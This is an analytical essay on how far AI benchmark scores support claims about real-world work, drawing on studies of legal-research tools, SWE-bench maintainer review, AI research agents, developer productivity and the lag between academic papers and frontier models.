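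The acceleration in 2024 is less certain. It appears in three of Epoch AI's four measures and under several ways of choosing the data, so the choice of models alone is unlikely to have produced it. But all three measures depend mostly on mathematics and programming, and a shift in the benchmarks could have contributed to the acceleration in each. The evidence supports the claim that scores in these areas rose faster once reasoning models arrived, but doesn't establish that AI capability in general began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, because that would require a given ECI gap to represent the same gain in capability before and after the benchmarks changed.

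## From a test score to a claim about real work

Even a solid trend in benchmark scores describes only tasks that people have already tested. A law firm considering buying an AI assistant wants to know how it will handle next month's research requests, which aren't on any benchmark. The firm has to infer this from the tested cases, and it can't tell from the scores alone which inference is right.

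### The same successes, different predictions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald first examined in 2031.

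Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to benchmarks. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of legal questions that each come with the relevant legal texts. The model might be good at legal reasoning, or it might only be good at legal questions when someone supplies the texts, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the test results, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law itself. Testing it on another thousand questions with the texts supplied wouldn't help to choose between them.

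Goodman answered that "green" has a long record of successful predictions and "grue" has none. "Good at legal reasoning" has a similar record for people, since someone who reasons well about a case they are given can usually learn to find cases themselves. It has much less of a record for language models, so Goodman's answer gives the broad description little support here.

Reynolds asks only that whoever extends a result state exactly which new cases it's supposed to cover, then look for evidence about the differences that could make the extension fail. Projectibility is whether such an extension is justified. It has to be judged separately for each inference, so the same 90% score can be good evidence about more questions of the same type but poor evidence about a lawyer's daily work.

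### When two sound studies don't join

People often combine several studies to get from a benchmark score to a claim about real work. One study might show that a model answers 90% of questions about a supplied text correctly. Another might show that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in draft memos from a research tool built on that model. These two results together don't establish that the memos will be accurate after review.

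But the tool could fail to find the most important case on 20% of requests, and a fifth of the final memos would then be defective even though both studies were right. The benchmark doesn't test searching, and a lawyer who only checks the citations in a draft won't notice that a case is missing.

Reynolds gives a similar example from real products. Vendors of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Researchers later found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

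Reynolds argues that, in general, good evidence for each of two consecutive inferences doesn't automatically support the two together. The end of the first inference has to match the start of the second in five respects, or there has to be evidence that the difference doesn't matter. In the legal example, a benchmark and a study at the firm differ in all five.

| | Benchmark | Study at the firm |
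|---|---|---|
| Object | A model | The model, a database, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Cases | Questions written to a template | Research requests from the firm's records |
| Conditions | Texts supplied | The tool searches for texts |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Defect left in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

Calling both of them tests of "legal tasks" hides these differences.

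Two studies can match in every respect and still give a wrong answer when combined. Suppose a strong system and a weak system each write 1,000 drafts, of which 10 and 90 are defective, and reviewers catch 90 of the 100 defects. Applying that 90% catch rate to each system predicts that 1 defective draft from the strong system and 9 from the weak one will get through review. But reviewers may catch only 5 of the strong system's errors, because they are subtle omissions, and 85 of the weak system's cruder ones. In that case, 5 defective drafts from each system get through.

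If $B$ is a system's benchmark result, $D$ the state of the draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo, the correct calculation is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

The average catch rate gives only $P(Z \mid D)$. It can replace $P(Z \mid D, B)$ if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark result doesn't help predict how well the review will go. In the example it helps a lot, because the reviewers miss half of the strong system's defects and about 6% of the weak one's.

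### A law firm tests its assistant

Reynolds works through a longer case with invented results. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model, and an employment-law group at an Ontario firm is considering a tool built on that model. The tool would search the firm's database and draft one-page memos for lawyers to check line by line. The firm would use it only for requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice a dismissed employee should get.

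The firm develops its instructions and scoring rules on older files, then tests the tool on 200 later requests of each kind. Before seeing any output, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite, so that they don't treat whatever the tool finds as the right answer. The tool then writes two drafts per request, one from ordinary search results and one from results with similar but irrelevant cases inserted near the top. A different lawyer reviews each version, and scorers who don't know which version they have count the defects before and after review.

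A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if a required authority is missing. The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate of up to 3%. It will approve a use only if the upper 95% confidence bound on that rate is below 3% and no citation to a nonexistent source survives review.

| Request and search | Defective drafts | Defective memos | 95% bound on defect rate | Result |
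|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The firm now has good evidence for one narrow use. It can't average the two kinds of request, because good termination memos don't make up for bad notice memos. It also can't assume the result will hold after the developer updates the model. Finding no false citations in 200 memos doesn't rule out future ones, since the same kind of bound would still allow a rate of up to about 1.5%.

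None of this confirms that the developer's benchmark predicts performance at the firm, because the firm tested only one tool. The benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so it can't explain why some memos were better than others. Checking the prediction would require running several tools with different scores on the same requests. Reynolds calls the firm's study a replacement for inference from the benchmark, because the firm can make its decision without settling whether the model is good at legal reasoning.

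This is expensive, and a small firm might reasonably settle for an audit of old files and a trial period in which nobody relies on the tool's memos. Reynolds accepts this lighter evidence for a narrower permission to use the tool.

### A stable average can hide what the next study needs

A developer can also make the next inference impossible by publishing only an average. Imagine a test of 100 items, which a developer runs once as written and once with irrelevant text added. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the score on item $i$. The average change and the average size of the changes are

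$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

Reynolds compares three models for which $L$ is zero. The first scores the same on each item in both runs. The second improves by 0.2 on 50 items and gets worse by 0.2 on the other 50, so its INS is 0.2. The third doesn't change either, but it does very badly on ten items, with an expected loss of 0.8 on each. A firm whose work resembles those ten items should avoid the third model, but it could not tell this from $L$ or INS.

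The second pattern occurs in real data. Reynolds cites a dataset of 32 model-benchmark pairings in which researchers added irrelevant text to the questions. The median pairing's average score changed by less than 1 percentage point, while scores on individual items changed by nearly 7 points on average. The pairings share items and related models, so they are much less informative than 32 separate experiments.

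To check whether statistics can separate stability from safety, Reynolds simulated a model like the third one, with the true values known in advance. Among the tenth of items that worsened most, the estimated change was 0.0013, and the true value was zero. Among the tenth with the highest expected loss, the estimated loss was 0.79, and the true value was 0.80. Both estimates were accurate, but anyone who saw only the first would have thought the model was fine. The simulation doesn't show how common such models are.

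Reynolds concludes that developers should keep results for individual items, along with the prompts and tools used, and show them to outside auditors if they can't publish them.

### Whether Kane already said this

One could object that Michael Kane's account of validity already covers this. Kane asks people to state every inference between a score and its use, and to support each assumption. Anyone who did that thoroughly would have to justify the inferences that connect one study to another.

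Reynolds largely concedes the point and says the principle doesn't fill a gap in Kane's theory. Kane also warned that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that this assumes a chain already exists, and that in AI the evidence usually comes from separate studies by developers, academics and customers, which someone joins up later. Someone then has to check deliberately whether the studies connect at all.

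That seems a fair reply, although it makes the contribution more a checklist than a theory. An evaluator can catch a study of the wrong object or outcome by comparing the five respects, but would need to know something about legal review to discover that reviewers miss a strong system's errors. Reynolds also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use the checklist make better decisions.

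### How far test scores carry over

Scores often predict performance well on more items of the same kind, which is the smallest step beyond the test itself. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), five models' pass rates on 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, were close to their pass rates on all 500. Prediction can also work across different kinds of task. The predictors built on 18 demand scales did almost as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones.

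Other scores don't even rank models correctly. Reynolds cites a study in which language models answered questionnaires designed to measure sexism and racism in people. The questionnaires correlated with each other much as psychological theory predicts. But for both traits, ranking the models by score gave the opposite order from ranking them by their behaviour on matched tasks.

METR's main experiment kept the coding problems from SWE-bench Verified but replaced the automatic tests with reviews by maintainers, the people who decide whether a real project accepts a change. METR recruited four maintainers from the three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

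METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a model's rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

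Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these faults. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise their work after comments. So the gap doesn't measure what the models are unable to do.

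METR may also have overestimated the gap somewhat. It assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests, after finding an acceptable change on only one of 27 problems it checked. But OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found tests that rejected correct solutions. If maintainers would have accepted some of those solutions, the true acceptance rates are higher than METR's estimates.

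The automatic scores correctly showed the direction of progress in at least one clear case. The share of changes that both passed the tests and were accepted by the maintainers rose a lot from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is much less certain that acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores. METR estimated a difference of 9.6 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the record-setting models.

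Code that maintainers would accept still might not save anyone time. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers were 20% slower at their tasks when they used AI tools. The data came from February to June 2025, when the best models could solve about 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) explains that a newer trial can't provide a reliable update because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the tools look less helpful than they are.

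### Agents on unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research ability ask a system to improve a fixed number, such as the speed of a training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also handle questions where nobody has specified what success looks like. They took one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question, and researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results.

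Claude Opus 4.8 ran on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. The graders gave the resulting papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and reviewed the literature, with almost no human help. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Strong results on engineering benchmarks predicted the agents' engineering performance better than the collaborators did. An earlier project by some of the same researchers supports this, since Claude Opus 4.6 built and released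 an iPhone app in a similar setup.

The agents failed mostly on judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, dropped them after small and weak experiments, and wrote papers about negative results. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and raised many of the objections the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

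Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, so the original harness probably doesn't explain the failures.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers who designed the experiment disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Anonymous peer review would remove some of these biases, but it's noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

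I think the experiment is good evidence that these agents couldn't turn strong engineering into a publishable paper on these questions. It's weaker evidence about whether they speed up AI research, because a researcher could supply the judgement and leave the engineering to an agent.

### More code and somewhat more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied people working with AI tools. They combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. They then compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't.

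Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The number of new apps on four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use didn't rise.

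Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity this low means that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard model with that elasticity, if coding $C$ and human work $H$ start at 1 and matter equally, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

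Increasing coding by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26% unless the human work also increased. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a very large gain on one task can produce only a modest gain in finished products.

The comparison isn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they are about to start more work. The number of saved changes is also a poor measure of their quality. Still, a forecast based on coding activity would so far have been far too high for releases and wrong about app use.

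### Conclusions about "AI" from older models

Academic papers often go further and draw conclusions about AI in general from the model they tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the usual gap between the two. They searched a database of academic work for papers on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026, which returned 112,303 results. They then used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients or grading essays.

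For each paper, they subtracted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of the best model tested from that of the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, or about eight months of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 15.5 points a year since April 2024. In about 82% of the papers, the best model tested scored lower than the best one available. That result depends only on the order of the models, not on the disputed size of ECI intervals.

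The size of the gap is much less certain, mainly because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was only 3.52. Researchers who record dates may also choose newer models, so this figure might not apply to the other papers.

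The gap grew by an estimated 4.07 points a year. Part of this growth would have happened even if academics had kept pace as well as before. Epoch AI reports an acceleration from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which would widen the gap from about 5.5 points to 10.3 if the delay stayed at eight months. That is an increase of about 4.8 points, whereas three years of growth at 4.07 points a year would add about 12, so a constant delay probably isn't the whole explanation.

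An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Among papers that tested models capable of extended reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether that feature was on. A reader who sees "AI fails at diagnosis" therefore often can't tell which system failed or what settings it used.

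Gringras and Salahshoor found no good evidence that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Their gap was 0.29 points smaller, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. The same lag still matters more for negative conclusions, because a newer and better model can usually do what an older one could, and it may also succeed where the older one failed. Nobody reran the papers' tests on newer models, so it's unknown how many of the reported failures would remain.
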